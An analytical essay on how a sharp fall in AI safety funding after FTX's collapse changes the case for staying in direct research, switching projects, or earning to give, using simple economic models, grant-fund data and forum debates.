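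Earlier work on the growth of social movements suggests the same. Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, modelled a movement that combines money and labour in a CES function and divides its members between direct work, recruitment and earning money. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, a summary of the project, concluded that a movement should eventually phase out earning to give as its capital grows. Applied to a large loss of capital, the argument implies that earning to give becomes more attractive again.

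The comparison is loose because that conclusion concerns the very long run and comes from a model in which all members are alike. According to the summary, earning to give might also still suit people who can earn far more than they can contribute directly. Even so, the economist Philip Trammell, who mentored the project, changed his mind because of it. He had argued in 2020 that the ratio of money to people would simply fluctuate. A sudden fall in funding could be one of those fluctuations, making donations more valuable for a few years without reversing the longer trend.

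### When less money makes workers more valuable

Here, two inputs "need each other" if more of one raises the marginal value of the other. Economists call such inputs Edgeworth complements. Gross substitutes can also be Edgeworth complements, which is why the value of a worker falls in the table even at σ = 2. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar result for the wider economy. In its main model, more AI raises wages even though σ between human labour and AI is also 2.

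The exception comes from diminishing returns to the field as a whole. If people do the best projects first, doubling both money and workers will less than double the results. Let γ measure these returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs multiplies results by 2^γ. Returns are constant when γ = 1.

With γ below 1, a fall in money changes a worker's value in two ways. Each worker has less computing power and support, which lowers it. But the field also gets less done, so better projects are still waiting for someone to do them, which raises it. Writing F for the CES function above, total results are F^γ, and:

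MPL = γ × (1 − a) × F^(γ − 1 + 1/σ) × L^(−1/σ)

F falls when K falls. MPL therefore falls with it only if the exponent on F is positive, which requires:

σ < 1/(1 − γ)

For example, if γ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. At σ = 2, halving the money would leave the value of a worker unchanged. At σ = 4, it would raise that value by about 8%.

If returns diminish fast enough, a fall in money can make a worker more valuable even when money does not replace workers very easily. Sempere writes the same exponent as 1 − η − ρ, where η measures how fast returns diminish and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. In one of his numerical examples, η is 1.1, which is slightly steeper than the case in which every doubling of results adds the same amount of good. A worker then gains value whenever σ is above 1/η, or about 0.91. At σ = 1, halving the money would make a worker about 3.5% more valuable. It is unclear whether returns in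 AI safety diminish that fast, so it is less certain that a worker loses value than that a worker loses value relative to a dollar.

The break-even donation falls either way, because γ changes MPL and MPK by the same proportion and so cancels out of their ratio. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 4, a worker becomes 8% more valuable but a dollar becomes 28% more valuable, and the break-even donation drops from $100,000 to about $68,000. The exception therefore does not weaken the case for earning to give to AI safety.

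The exception matters more for people thinking of moving to another cause, who take their labour away and donate nothing to AI safety. But if donors were paying their salaries, leaving still frees that money. In the same example, counting the freed salary, the field loses about 13% less when an average worker leaves than it did before funding fell. The exception applies in full only to people paid by someone else, such as a government or an AI company.

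### What the model leaves out

A field can have more junior applicants than it can employ and still be unable to find people to lead research teams. In 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its article on talent gaps saying that it had become much more useful to ask which specific skills a problem lacks. After a fall in funding, the break-even donation could be high for an experienced research manager and below zero for a newcomer who needs a lot of that manager's time.

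Valuing workers in proportion to their productivity also understates the gap between strong and weak ones. Christiano noted that someone who does two-thirds as much work is worth much less than two-thirds as much, because they need as much training and management as anyone else. Xu pointed out that one person with twice the talent is worth more than two ordinary hires, because the two have to coordinate with each other.

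An employer may also replace the person who leaves. The field then loses only the difference in productivity between the two workers, but it saves no salary. If an average worker replaces someone twice as productive, the break-even donation in the example is $200,000 before the fall and $100,000 after it at σ = 1. If the replacement is just as good, any donation is a gain. But an organisation that has just lost a third of its budget may well leave the post empty.

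Returns to funding are less smooth than the model's curves, because a project may need a minimum sum to go ahead. Suppose an experiment needs $2 million of computing power and the team has $1.5 million left. A new donor's $100,000 achieves nothing unless other people supply the remaining $400,000, while a donor who can give the full $500,000 makes the experiment possible. A fall in money can therefore make small donations less valuable and large ones more valuable, and small donors may do better by giving through a fund that combines their money.

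The model also covers only one year. The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage eased within weeks of its appeal in 2023, so anyone who had left the field that August because of the fund's finances would have relied on a figure that soon changed. The funding someone expects over the rest of their career matters more than its level in the month they decide.

Finally, the model assumes that more work is always better. In a footnote, jefftk wrote that someone who is very bad at direct work might have a break-even donation well below zero, because it is much easier to do damage by being bad at direct work than by being bad at earning to give. For example, a careless policy campaign could make officials less willing to listen to the next one. A person doing that kind of harm should stop however much money is available, and extra funding for their work would make things worse.

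## The case for staying and changing the projects instead

When the funding bar rises, projects just above the old bar lose their money and better ones keep it. People on the better projects have no new reason to leave, and those on the weaker ones can look for a stronger AI safety project before they consider another cause or earning to give.

### What a higher bar removes

Benjamin Todd (2022) made this argument in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, before FTX failed, and applied the idea of a bar to jobs as well as grants. He guessed that the bar for longtermist work had fallen from 10 units of cost-effectiveness in 2015 to 2, then risen to 3 when markets dropped. A project worth 6 units was well above the bar both before and after that rise. He thought estimates of value were so uncertain that a twofold change in the bar would alter few decisions, though a fivefold or tenfold change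 might.

How much the field loses depends on how unequal its projects are. Suppose they all cost the same, and that only 35% as many projects reach any given standard as reach half of it. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent, α, of 1.5. If the bar rises by a factor k, then:

share of projects that survive = k^(−α)

share of total value that survives = k^(1−α)

If the threshold rises from 2 units to 3, funders drop 46% of the projects but lose only 18% of the value. The exponent behind these figures is invented, and the result requires funders to rank projects accurately. If they did no better than chance, dropping 46% of the projects would lose 46% of the value. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications carefully only near its threshold, so a project that easily passed at 2.0 might have had only a rough score when the threshold reached 2.9.

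The Long-Term Future Fund's sample projects suggest which work would lose funding first. Each row below describes a project the fund might add if it had the amount shown to spend over six months.

| Budget | Example of an added project | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | four months of a vital senior contractor's time at a leading AI safety organisation | $40,000 |
| $1 million | four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
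| $5 million | nine months of research on safety evaluations by a new machine learning graduate, with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations | $58,000 |
| $10 million | extra money for a student's master's degree in philosophy | $12,000 |

The fund's bar before November 2022 matches the $7.5 million row, and its bar for the following eight months matches the $5 million row. The field loses some communications training in the fall from $7.5 million to $5 million. It also loses the graduate's research in a fall to $1 million, so the argument for staying works better for a moderate fall than for a very large one.

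### The cost of leaving

People who leave may not come back. Karnofsky (2022), *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, announced Open Philanthropy's pause. In a November 2022 comment on it, a forum user called Jakob predicted that some founders who suddenly lost their funding would drop out of the movement or choose less ambitious projects. Another forum user warned that employees of stranded organisations would soon accept other jobs and take their knowledge with them.

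A later commenter considered what happens when money returns. Suppose the field can normally take on 100 people a year, and a surge in funding raises that to 300. Its organizations will want to recruit the people who ranked 101st to 200th in earlier years. By then, many of them will have careers elsewhere and will have to take a pay cut to return. The commenter wanted the field to treat them as a reserve, inviting them to conferences and making it easy for them to keep their knowledge up to date.

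Expertise takes longer to rebuild in some roles than in others. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) guessed that about twice as many people could contribute within a month of being hired as there were places for them. He put the figure at up to 20 times for people who could contribute within six months with decent mentoring. An experienced machine learning engineer could therefore leave and come back fairly easily. Hobbhahn accepted that mentors were scarce, though he thought many people could learn to lead a small research team by trying it. The expertise argument applies best to people who already mentor others, run teams or know one line of research unusually well.

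The length of the absence matters too. Suppose someone produces v a year in AI safety and would produce w a year elsewhere. They leave for T years, spend the first s of those retraining, and need r years to catch up when they return. Leaving does more good if:

w/v > (T + r)/(T − s)

If retraining and catching up each take six months, a two-year absence is worthwhile only if the other work is at least 67% more valuable per year. For a ten-year absence, 11% is enough. A short funding drop is therefore a poor reason for someone with a paid job in the field to leave it. The calculation is different for people whose funding has stopped, because they may produce very little if they stay.

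Personal fit also favours staying in AI safety, but it means that a researcher whose project falls below the bar cannot simply switch to a higher-ranked one. Someone who is much better at AI safety than at anything else may still be much better at some safety projects than others. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a lot of weight to the match between applicant and project. It advised applicants not to copy the projects at the top of its list, because it did not expect that to improve their chances or their results.

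Some AI safety workers can keep doing the same kind of work with different funding. AI companies and governments already employ safety researchers. Hobbhahn suggested that new groups could also try government grants, philanthropists outside effective altruism, and venture capital. He warned that government schemes were often opaque and less likely to pay out than effective altruist funders. Investors eventually want a product, so a founder who hides a safety mission from them is likely to come into conflict with them. A firm that sells tests of AI models can probably satisfy investors more easily than someone studying abstract theory.

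### Ways to balance the budget

A forum post from November 2022 began with an identity:

number of donors × average donation = number of grants × average grant

When a large donor leaves, total donations fall. Someone then has to find more donors, persuade donors to give more, or make fewer or smaller grants. Donations and grants have to match only over the long run, because a foundation with savings can spend more than it receives for years.

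The effects of these changes multiply, so moderate ones can close a large gap. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and its largest donor, who gives half of that, leaves. If the number of remaining donors grows by 20% and each gives 20% more, donations rise from $50 million to $72 million. If funders also make 15% fewer grants and each grant is 15% smaller, spending falls to about $72 million.

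#### More donors and larger gifts

Jack Lewars (2022), in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, wanted the movement to depend less on two fortunes by recruiting more small donors and more very rich ones. Each small donor matters less, but together they make funding steadier, and a large pool of them occasionally includes someone with a fortune. Lewars ran One for the World, which recruits small donors, so he had a stake in this recommendation. But he accepted that a few large gifts would probably still supply most of the money.

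Asking existing donors to diversify their wealth is difficult. Selling could push down the share price, and Lewars thought that asking the FTX founders to sell might have put them off donating at all. According to the November 2022 post, finding another billionaire would probably not be easy, since the movement would presumably have done it already. A commenter replied to Lewars that recruiters had concentrated on young technology billionaires and neglected older ones in traditional industries. Lewars liked the idea but expected some of these older billionaires to believe that giving should be local.

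The post also proposed asking governments and AI companies for money, and existing donors to give more. Company money creates a conflict of interest for groups that criticise or test the companies' products. Existing donors can respond quickly, as the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 appeal showed, though on a much smaller scale. The post's remaining suggestion was to go back to encouraging earning to give.

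#### Fewer grants

The post suggested that funders making fewer grants should move away from long shots and towards safer projects, because long shots make more sense when funders have more money than good ideas. The drawback, in its author's view, was that this would favour global health, where results are easier to predict, over work on catastrophic risks. A commenter who had worked in venture capital and co-founded nonprofits thought that backing risky projects suited a movement that was still discovering what works.

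A higher funding bar does not in itself favour safe projects. A grant with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value is worth 10 units on average, so it beats a grant certain to produce 5, whether the bar is 2 or 3. A small fund that can afford only a few grants has more reason to be cautious, because it could easily end up with nothing.

#### Cheaper projects

Academics are cheap for donors because universities often pay them already, so a grant might need to cover only a research assistant or some computing time. The post therefore recommended approaching established philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists. However, most existing academic safety groups seem to rely on the same donors as everyone else, so the saving comes mainly from professors who are new to the subject, and they would have to want to work on it.

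Another proposal was to shift research back towards theory, because experiments that train large language models are expensive. But according to Hobbhahn's essay, experiments on current systems already provide useful feedback, especially in testing models and working out how they function internally. The Long-Term Future Fund's list does not suggest a general preference for theory either. The fund ranked its $120,000 language model project above the cheaper theoretical one, although the theorist's weak record may explain that. A funder who picks the cheaper subject without considering value per dollar could end up with less useful research.

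The post also favoured prizes for finished work. A prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the researcher, who probably knows more about the project's chances. But the researcher has to pay rent before winning, which is hardest for people who have just lost a grant. A commenter on another site thought prizes had spread because funders had more money than projects ready to start, and expected many prizes to disappear after FTX's collapse. Someone else thought an earlier prize had mostly rewarded established people who would have done the work anyway.

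The most direct way to save money is to lower pay. The post first claimed that the movement could have hired twice as many researchers at half the salary, then revised this to 1.25 times as many at 80%. Both versions would cost the same as before, so the proposal depends on how many good people would accept the lower salary. In a report on its winter 2023–24 programme for new researchers, MATS (2024) said it had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from former participants. At the lower rate, the same stipend budget covers a third more hours. A short training programme can probably cut pay more safely than an employer trying to keep an experienced engineer with a family. Some projects also had little left to cut. One person who worked on a Future Fund project described several of the fund's projects as lean, with remote staff and no offices.

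### Bridge grants or exit grants

Jakob wanted Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending significantly for about a year to help projects that had lost their FTX funding. Open Philanthropy had often said that it lacked good projects that were ready to start, and now it could fund projects that were already running and that people it trusted had vetted. Bridge grants would keep these projects going until they found new funders. Jakob also thought that more future founders would take on ambitious projects if they saw the movement act as an "insurer of last resort".

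James Ozden objected that the Future Fund had vetted these projects when money was plentiful, so its approval did not mean that they met the new bar. He expected one or two years of weak growth and worried that some projects would never find another funder, in which case supporting them for one to three years would be a poor use of money. He preferred exit grants of about three months to help people move on to other projects. He thought a movement devoted to effectiveness should accept that some charities ought to close, and that keeping weak ones open would harm its judgement.

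Michael Dickens agreed with both of them that there were more projects ready for funding and that the bar had to rise. Jakob then accepted a somewhat higher bar and proposed asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about. This partly answers Ozden, because a ranking of the approved projects is still useful even if approval under a low bar means less once the bar has risen. Another commenter, Denkenberger, thought the movement could justify spending at least as much as it had in 2022 if it expected to attract new billionaires.

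The better choice depends on how far a project is below the bar and how much it would cost to restart. Both kinds of grant pay for the first three months, so a one-year bridge costs nine more months of the project's budget. Suppose each dollar spent on the project does 80% as much good as a dollar at the new bar. The bridge then wastes 20% of the nine months' budget, or 1.8 months' worth. If closing and restarting would cost six months' budget, the bridge is worthwhile if there is more than a 30% chance that someone will want to restart the project. If each dollar does only 40% as much good, that chance has to exceed 90%.

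So Jakob's argument is stronger for projects just below the bar whose teams would be hard to reassemble, and Ozden's is stronger for projects that are clearly weaker or easy to restart. The calculation leaves out the effect on future founders, which is hard to measure. A reputation for helping good projects through a crisis would probably encourage founders, even without a promise to rescue every project.

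Open Philanthropy's policy was closer to Ozden's. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it said it would judge these projects by its usual standard, with a higher bar, but would give some weight to stability and continuity. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace money from FTX and was turned down. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the same happened to at least one other group that trained or recruited people for the field. AI Safety Camp still survived, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) lists it as operating on $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

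A commenter on Open Philanthropy's invitation suggested that it promise to cover any legal claims against people who had received FTX money but feared having to return it. The commenter thought this would be cheaper than bridge funding, since it would cost little if few claims succeeded. Another commenter replied that creditors are more likely to sue someone who has insurance. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such a guarantee.

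### What an organisation should cut first

An organisation that loses part of its income can often keep its best work by closing its weakest. Cutting every team by the same percentage is usually a mistake, because it takes money from valuable work to preserve work that is worth less. This order is more sensible:

1. Stop anything that seems harmful. This applies whatever the budget.
2. Delay new programmes and leave vacant posts empty. Both are easy to reverse.
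3. Score each remaining part by adding the value it will produce this year to the expected cost of stopping it, then dividing by its yearly cost.
4. Close the parts with the lowest scores until the budget balances.

When an organisation stops part of its work, the expected cost is the cost of restarting that part later multiplied by the chance that the organisation will want to. As a hypothetical example, an organisation might spend $1 million a year and have to save $300,000.

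| Part | Yearly cost | Value this year | Expected cost of stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreats and travel | $100,000 | $70,000 | $0 | 0.7 |
| Second training course | $200,000 | $160,000 | $20,000 | 0.9 |
| Long-running study | $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | 1.4 |
| Core research team | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | 2.5 |

The organisation should cut the retreats and the second course, which together save exactly $300,000, and keep the long-running study. The study offers the least value per dollar this year, but a gap in its data could ruin it, while the organisation can book another retreat whenever it has the money.

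The people doing the scoring may not be neutral. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* includes a comment on why founders and funders often disagree about closing a project. A founder who still believes in the work has reason to change direction and look for other money, while a funder may do more good by moving the money to a project that is already succeeding. An outside adviser could help with the scoring, particularly when a founder's own programme ranks near the bottom.

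Organisations should also tell people quickly when funding is delayed. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure of its future income. It was right to delay the lowest-ranked grants, but one person who had applied in late April reported getting no decision, no notice of the delay, and no reply to two emails over four months. The fund apologised. People who know that their grant is on hold can look for other work rather than risk using up their savings while they wait.

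### People below the new bar

The argument for staying is least convincing for people who cannot get funding. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund funded 263 of 878 applications (30%). Linchuan Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a highly selective university who wanted to do independent research or study the field. This applicant had above-average ability and some relevant experience, but the proposal was not especially compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just above the bar used before November 2022 and slightly below the later bar.

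A higher funding bar excludes untested people as well as weak projects. Some of those people would have become very good, and funders lose the chance to find out which.

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, described the same problem after FTX collapsed. The collapse had come just as many capable people were entering the field, and funding had not kept up. Open Philanthropy had been slow to fill many of its roles in this area, and other large funders had been slow to join in. Gooen was willing to bet that a number of AI people who seemed capable but were now below the bar for funding could have got money from the Future Fund, and probably from Open Philanthropy even before that. He still thought the field could use great talent but advised caution to anyone planning to enter it through a nonprofit job or a grant.

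Hobbhahn reported something similar in September 2023. He had just founded Apollo Research, and thought the applicants in its hiring round at the time could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Both accounts are informal, and Hobbhahn admitted that as a founder he was biased towards thinking the field needed more organisations. But he had seen the applications, and his account strongly suggests that some capable candidates were missing out.

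A rejected grant application is poor evidence about what the applicant should do next. In a discussion of an earlier Long-Term Future Fund round, a commenter argued that a fund which refuses to pay someone $X an hour must value their work at less than $X, so the applicant would do more good by earning $X elsewhere and donating it. A fund manager replied that many rejected applicants could have proposed other projects the manager would have been more excited to fund. Some would probably do better by earning to give, but the manager could not tell which from a single application.

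#### Where rejected applicants go

Nobody seems to have followed rejected applicants systematically. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 training programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of the people it rejected. Each programme scores its applicants and keeps their contact details, so it could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out.

The available evidence is anecdotal. One forum user knew many people below the bar who were working as software engineers or living on short grants while they learned new skills. A couple of others had decided to do a master's degree or a PhD. This account covers only one person's acquaintances and leaves out anyone who had lost touch with the field.

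MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or 26%, had applied before. This does not give the share of all rejected applicants who came back. MATS also asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done without it, and let them choose several answers. About 24% mentioned independent safety research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company that did not work on AI alignment. All of them had been accepted, so rejected applicants may have had worse options.

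One worry is that rejected applicants will take jobs making AI systems more capable. Hobbhahn thought this could happen. *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI* raises the same concern and doubts that many would move to biosecurity or animal welfare. Neither had data. In one survey of former MATS participants, 3.7% reported working on AI capabilities. In a rough count covering more than 600 people from nine fellowships, about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These figures are low, but they cover only people who got into a programme, and the share could easily be higher among those who did not, since they had fewer chances to find safety work.

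People also disagree about how much harm such jobs do. Some argue that a worker who cares about safety takes a place that would otherwise go to someone who does not. But if the work does speed up dangerous AI, a funder that turns away a capable engineer may lose their safety research and also lead them to take a job that adds to the danger.

#### How long to keep trying

Rejection is still common now that money is plentiful. MATS (2026) had about 120 places for those 2,200 applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with an organisation that received 670 applications for one job, and with a hiring manager whose rounds regularly included at least 20 people who looked ready to advance.

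People with small projects have more places to apply for funding than in 2023. According to *Closing the LTFF*, Lightcone Commons planned to give out $15–25 million in its first round and then hold another about every three months. It can fund individuals and companies as well as charities. The new Transformative AI Fund takes applications from individuals at any time.

Programmes could also keep more people in the field by changing how they reject them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises the practice of sending everyone the same rejection letter, however close they came to being accepted. If applicants knew how close they came, those who narrowly missed out would have a reason to apply again, and those far below the standard could stop spending months on applications.

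*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written after about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships from March 2025, recommends starting the work without waiting for an offer. The advice is only for people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Hobbhahn thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk of independent research, so this way of staying excludes many experienced people.

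For someone without savings, the earlier formula gives a rough limit. If staying would mean a full year with no funding and no useful output, work of equal value elsewhere justifies a two-year absence. They can also take an ordinary software job while waiting for the next funding round, provided they keep up with the research and still want to return.

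## The case for earning to give

A safety researcher who takes an ordinary software job between grants could keep the job and fund someone else's research. 80,000 Hours' main guide to this choice, *Earning to give*, puts the usual donation at 20–50% of salary. It counts a job as earning to give only if the worker believes the job is harmless or useful in itself.

### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours promoted earning to give heavily in its early years. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk from October 2021, Todd recalled that MacAskill had made the case for earning to give to Bankman-Fried at a student event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012.

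80,000 Hours (2015) published a post by MacAskill in July 2015 to correct the impression that it mainly recommended earning to give. He wrote that the share of people for whom it was the best option had fallen over time, and suggested that about 15% of altruistic graduates from good universities should plan to earn to give long term. A follow-up, *Should you switch away from earning to give*, reported that only 10% of people at the movement's main conference planned to do so. It also warned that the movement's community-building would be in a very precarious position if it relied on one or a few donors. By 2021 it was roughly in that position.

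Late that year, with about $50 billion committed, Todd wrote *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*. He still thought earning to give probably did more good than the vast majority of careers, but he advised people already doing it to seriously consider switching, because the new money had created chances to do even more good in other work.

Todd revised this after FTX failed. In *My updates after FTX* (March 2023), he estimated that an extra dollar had become about twice as valuable to the movement's causes since the previous summer, and that the funding bar had also doubled. Capital had fallen by a factor of about three, but his estimate also counted future donations. He thought FTX's failure implied little about moderate earning to give, such as working as a software engineer and donating. He had become more sceptical of promoting ambitious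 earning to give, such as trying to become a billionaire, because it gives one person a lot of influence, may attract reckless people and now had a bad track record.

80,000 Hours changed its advice in May 2023. It had once featured Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give and now used him as a warning. It wrote more about harm and corruption, and expressed more doubt about highly ambitious earning to give without ruling it out. It also moved founding new projects from its priority career paths to its high-impact options that are especially competitive, partly because funding fell after FTX and partly because so many new projects had started that another typical one was probably worth less. Its list of changes contains no advice to leave existing safety jobs to earn to give.

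### How many people do it and what they give

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 15% of respondents named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from about 10% in 2022. That is around 300 of roughly 2,000 respondents. There are certainly more people earning to give, but the total is hard to estimate because nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement.

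The survey last asked about donations in 2020. A member of the survey team gave the figures in a July 2025 forum discussion, *Debate: Are enough EAs earning to give?* (an EA is an effective altruist). Among people who said they were earning to give:

- The median donation was $2,000 a year, and the median share of income was 4.58%.
- About 30% gave at least a tenth of their income.
- About 38% gave less than $1,000, including 13% who gave nothing.
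- About 21% gave $20,000 or more.

Most of them were therefore giving far less than the 20–50% in 80,000 Hours' description. Many were new to the movement, and some may have been saving to give later. People who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around 20% of their income, or about $20,000. Today's newcomers may not reach the same level, though, because people who lost interest in donating probably also stopped answering the survey.

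### What extra donors add

Todd's 2021 post explains why a small donor can do about as much good per dollar as a large foundation. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy also funds. If Open Philanthropy does not change its grant, the centre has $1,000 more, and the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of that grant. If Open Philanthropy gives the centre $1,000 less next time, it can spend that money on another project near its bar, the minimum good per dollar it will fund. In both cases, the gift does about as much good as the foundation's marginal grant. So when a foundation's bar doubles, a small donor's dollar does roughly twice as much good.

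Whether that justifies a career change still depends on how much someone could donate compared with their break-even donation.

#### Steadier funding

Abraham Rowe, who founded an animal welfare charity and later worked at Rethink Priorities, argued for more donors in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023). In his experience, many of the movement's organisations get more than 95% of their budget from two or three donors, or even one. He compared three ways to raise $1 million:

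- one donor gives $850,000 and smaller donors give the rest
- 40,000 people give $25 each
- 100 people give $10,000 each

Most organisations can use only the first option, and almost none can use the second. Rowe preferred the third because a charity can keep 100 donors informed with a few dozen emails a year and can survive losing some of them.

Having many donors can protect a charity from a sudden large loss of income. Suppose every donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. A charity that gets 85% of its income from one donor has a 10% chance of losing that 85%. A charity with 100 equal donors loses about 10% of its income in an average year, and its chance of losing 20% or more is only about 1 in 500. This assumes that donors stop independently, which is too optimistic if most of them work in the same industry.

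Rowe also thought that many donors leaving at once probably indicates something about the charity's work, whereas a single donor may leave for private reasons. And he wanted funding to better reflect the views of the whole community. That could work against AI safety, since some of the new donors would prefer animal welfare or global health.

#### Work that large funders avoid or miss

A large foundation may avoid useful projects for reasons unrelated to their quality. In December 2024, Todd reported in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, which had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Drawing on his experience advising a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, he estimated that groups in the dropped categories faced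 a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. A donor free to fund them could therefore do more good per dollar than Good Ventures could with grants that just met its own bar.

Some projects are also too small to get large grants. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000. In his 2021 post he also pointed to political campaigns, many of which cannot accept more than about $5,000 from each donor, and to people whom the donor knows personally but grantmakers have never met. The largest funder has also called for more funders, publishing *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* in October 2025.

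#### Flexibility and savings

Donors can switch causes more easily than specialists can. 80,000 Hours considers this flexibility one of the main advantages of earning to give, particularly for people unsure which problem matters most.

People who earn to give can also save while money is plentiful. In 2021 Todd suggested that small donors could build up a reserve in case the large donors spent their fortunes and no new large donors appeared. Suppose a dollar saved now would do twice as much good as a dollar given now if funding falls, but only 80% as much if it does not. Saving is then better if the chance of a fall is more than one in six. A donor with savings can also help within weeks of a fall, while someone who only then starts looking for a better-paid job will need much longer.

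### Three ways to earn to give

#### Ordinary salaries

Teachers, nurses and junior engineers can often give a few thousand dollars a year. Gifts of this size are most useful to very small projects. Rowe started his charity from an apartment in 2016 while earning about $35,000 a year, and spent around $300 a month of his own money on it. A stranger's gift of about $500 let the project buy supplies or hire a contractor for the first time.

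AI safety has fewer projects this cheap. A commenter on Rowe's post pointed out that many salaries in longtermist organisations are above $100,000, so $75,000 no longer pays for one employee for a year. Most ordinary donors would have to pay for part of a larger project, usually by giving to a fund.

#### High salaries

80,000 Hours' standard example is Jeff Kaufman, the blogger mentioned earlier as jefftk. To illustrate his time as a software engineer at Google, it uses a salary of $250,000 and donations of $125,000, enough to pay almost two charity chief executives at its assumed salary of $65,000. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over 13 years. In 2022 he left Google to work on detecting pandemics, and he now expects to do most of his good through that work.

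80,000 Hours' comparison leaves the engineer $125,000 to live on but doesn't account for tax. Under the 2026 federal rates, a single American who earned $250,000 and gave half to registered charities would owe about $38,000 in income and payroll tax, leaving roughly $87,000 before state tax. Without the donation, the tax would be about $67,000. The $125,000 gift therefore costs the donor about $97,000 in take-home pay. Giving the same amount directly to an independent researcher would cost the full $125,000, because gifts to individuals are not deductible.

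To give several hundred thousand dollars a year, people usually need a job such as quantitative trading, which uses mathematical models to trade in financial markets. 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are very competitive. Todd suggested that anyone giving $100,000 to $2 million a year could choose projects themselves, by specialising in one area and spending a day or two a month looking for projects that the big funders had missed.

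#### Start-ups

Founders usually have little to give for years and a small chance of giving a very large amount. A founder with a 1 in 1,000 chance of donating $1 billion would have an expected donation of $1 million, slightly less than the engineer above would give in ten years. If 100 such founders tried this, there would be a 90% chance that none succeeded, so a field that has just lost its main donor could not rely on their donations.

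Success would also leave the field dependent on one person's fortune and judgement again, which was the original problem. Founding a company may still be right for someone with much better odds than these, but it is a slow response to a fall in funding and does little to make funding steadier.

### Replacing $100 million a year

Suppose a donor who gives $100 million a year to AI safety stops giving. The number of people needed to replace that money depends on how much each gives.

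| Donor | Yearly gift | Donors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median person earning to give in the 2020 survey | $2,000 | 50,000 |
| Median for people who joined between 2009 and 2014 | $20,000 | 5,000 |
| Engineer giving half of a $250,000 salary | $125,000 | 800 |
| Trader or successful founder | $1 million | 100 |

Rowe applied the $20,000 row to all of the movement's causes together and thought that finding a few thousand more donors was ambitious but possible. If only a third of their money went to AI safety, the field would need 15,000 donors. If the roughly 300 people in the 2024 survey each gave $20,000 to AI safety, they would raise about $6 million.

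#### Where the donors would come from

AI safety workers could not close this gap by leaving to earn to give without badly damaging the field. Someone who leaves a $100,000 donor-funded job and gives the field $125,000 a year narrows the gap by $225,000. At that rate, about 440 people would have to leave, or 40% of the field's estimated 1,100 workers in 2025.

Most of the new donors would have to be people who care about AI safety but work elsewhere. One participant in the 2025 debate strongly opposed a general move of direct workers into earning to give, but thought that people outside direct work should take it up, ideally after ruling out direct work. Another compared effective altruism to a religion, in which few people become clergy, and said it would be surprising if 85% of effective altruists were best suited to jobs doing good directly.

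The comparison works better for jobs at the movement's own organisations than for direct work in general. As someone replied, there are useful jobs elsewhere, such as working for a member of Congress, and earning a lot of money is also hard. Still, competition for safety jobs is intense. A capable applicant who would only narrowly beat the next candidate gives up little direct impact by taking a well-paid job instead, and their donations add to their impact.

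#### How long it would take

An experienced machine learning engineer may be able to find a $250,000 job within months. A newcomer who starts on $120,000 and gets a 10% rise every year would need almost eight years to reach the same salary. If 800 newcomers each gave 20% of their pay, they would raise about $19 million in their first year.

People may also overestimate how fast their giving will grow. When 80,000 Hours surveyed people earning to give in 2014, respondents had donated an average of $13,000 in the previous year and expected to reach $56,000 within three years, which would have required growth of about 63% a year. A smaller follow-up found an average of $16,500 for 2014, an increase of 27%. At that rate, it would take about six years to reach $56,000. This is only a rough guide because the two samples were different.

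Someone who began retraining in November 2022 would still have been earning very little ten months later, when the worst of the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage ended. Retraining to earn to give therefore makes sense if funding will probably stay low for most of a decade, but much less sense if it will be low for only a year.

### Small gifts beside large funders

Todd argued that a donor with $20,000 should ask how much good it can do, whatever other people are spending. Donating that sum can seem pointless because it is about 0.002% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. But if it pays for two months of useful research, it does so whether the field's total budget is $10 million or $1 billion. The total matters only because the best projects may already be funded, and the funding bar accounts for that.

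A more serious worry is that small donors choose badly. As Todd acknowledged, large funders have already considered and rejected many of the groups that say they need money. A donor who sees only a group's request for money may not know why it was rejected, and giving through a fund avoids this problem.

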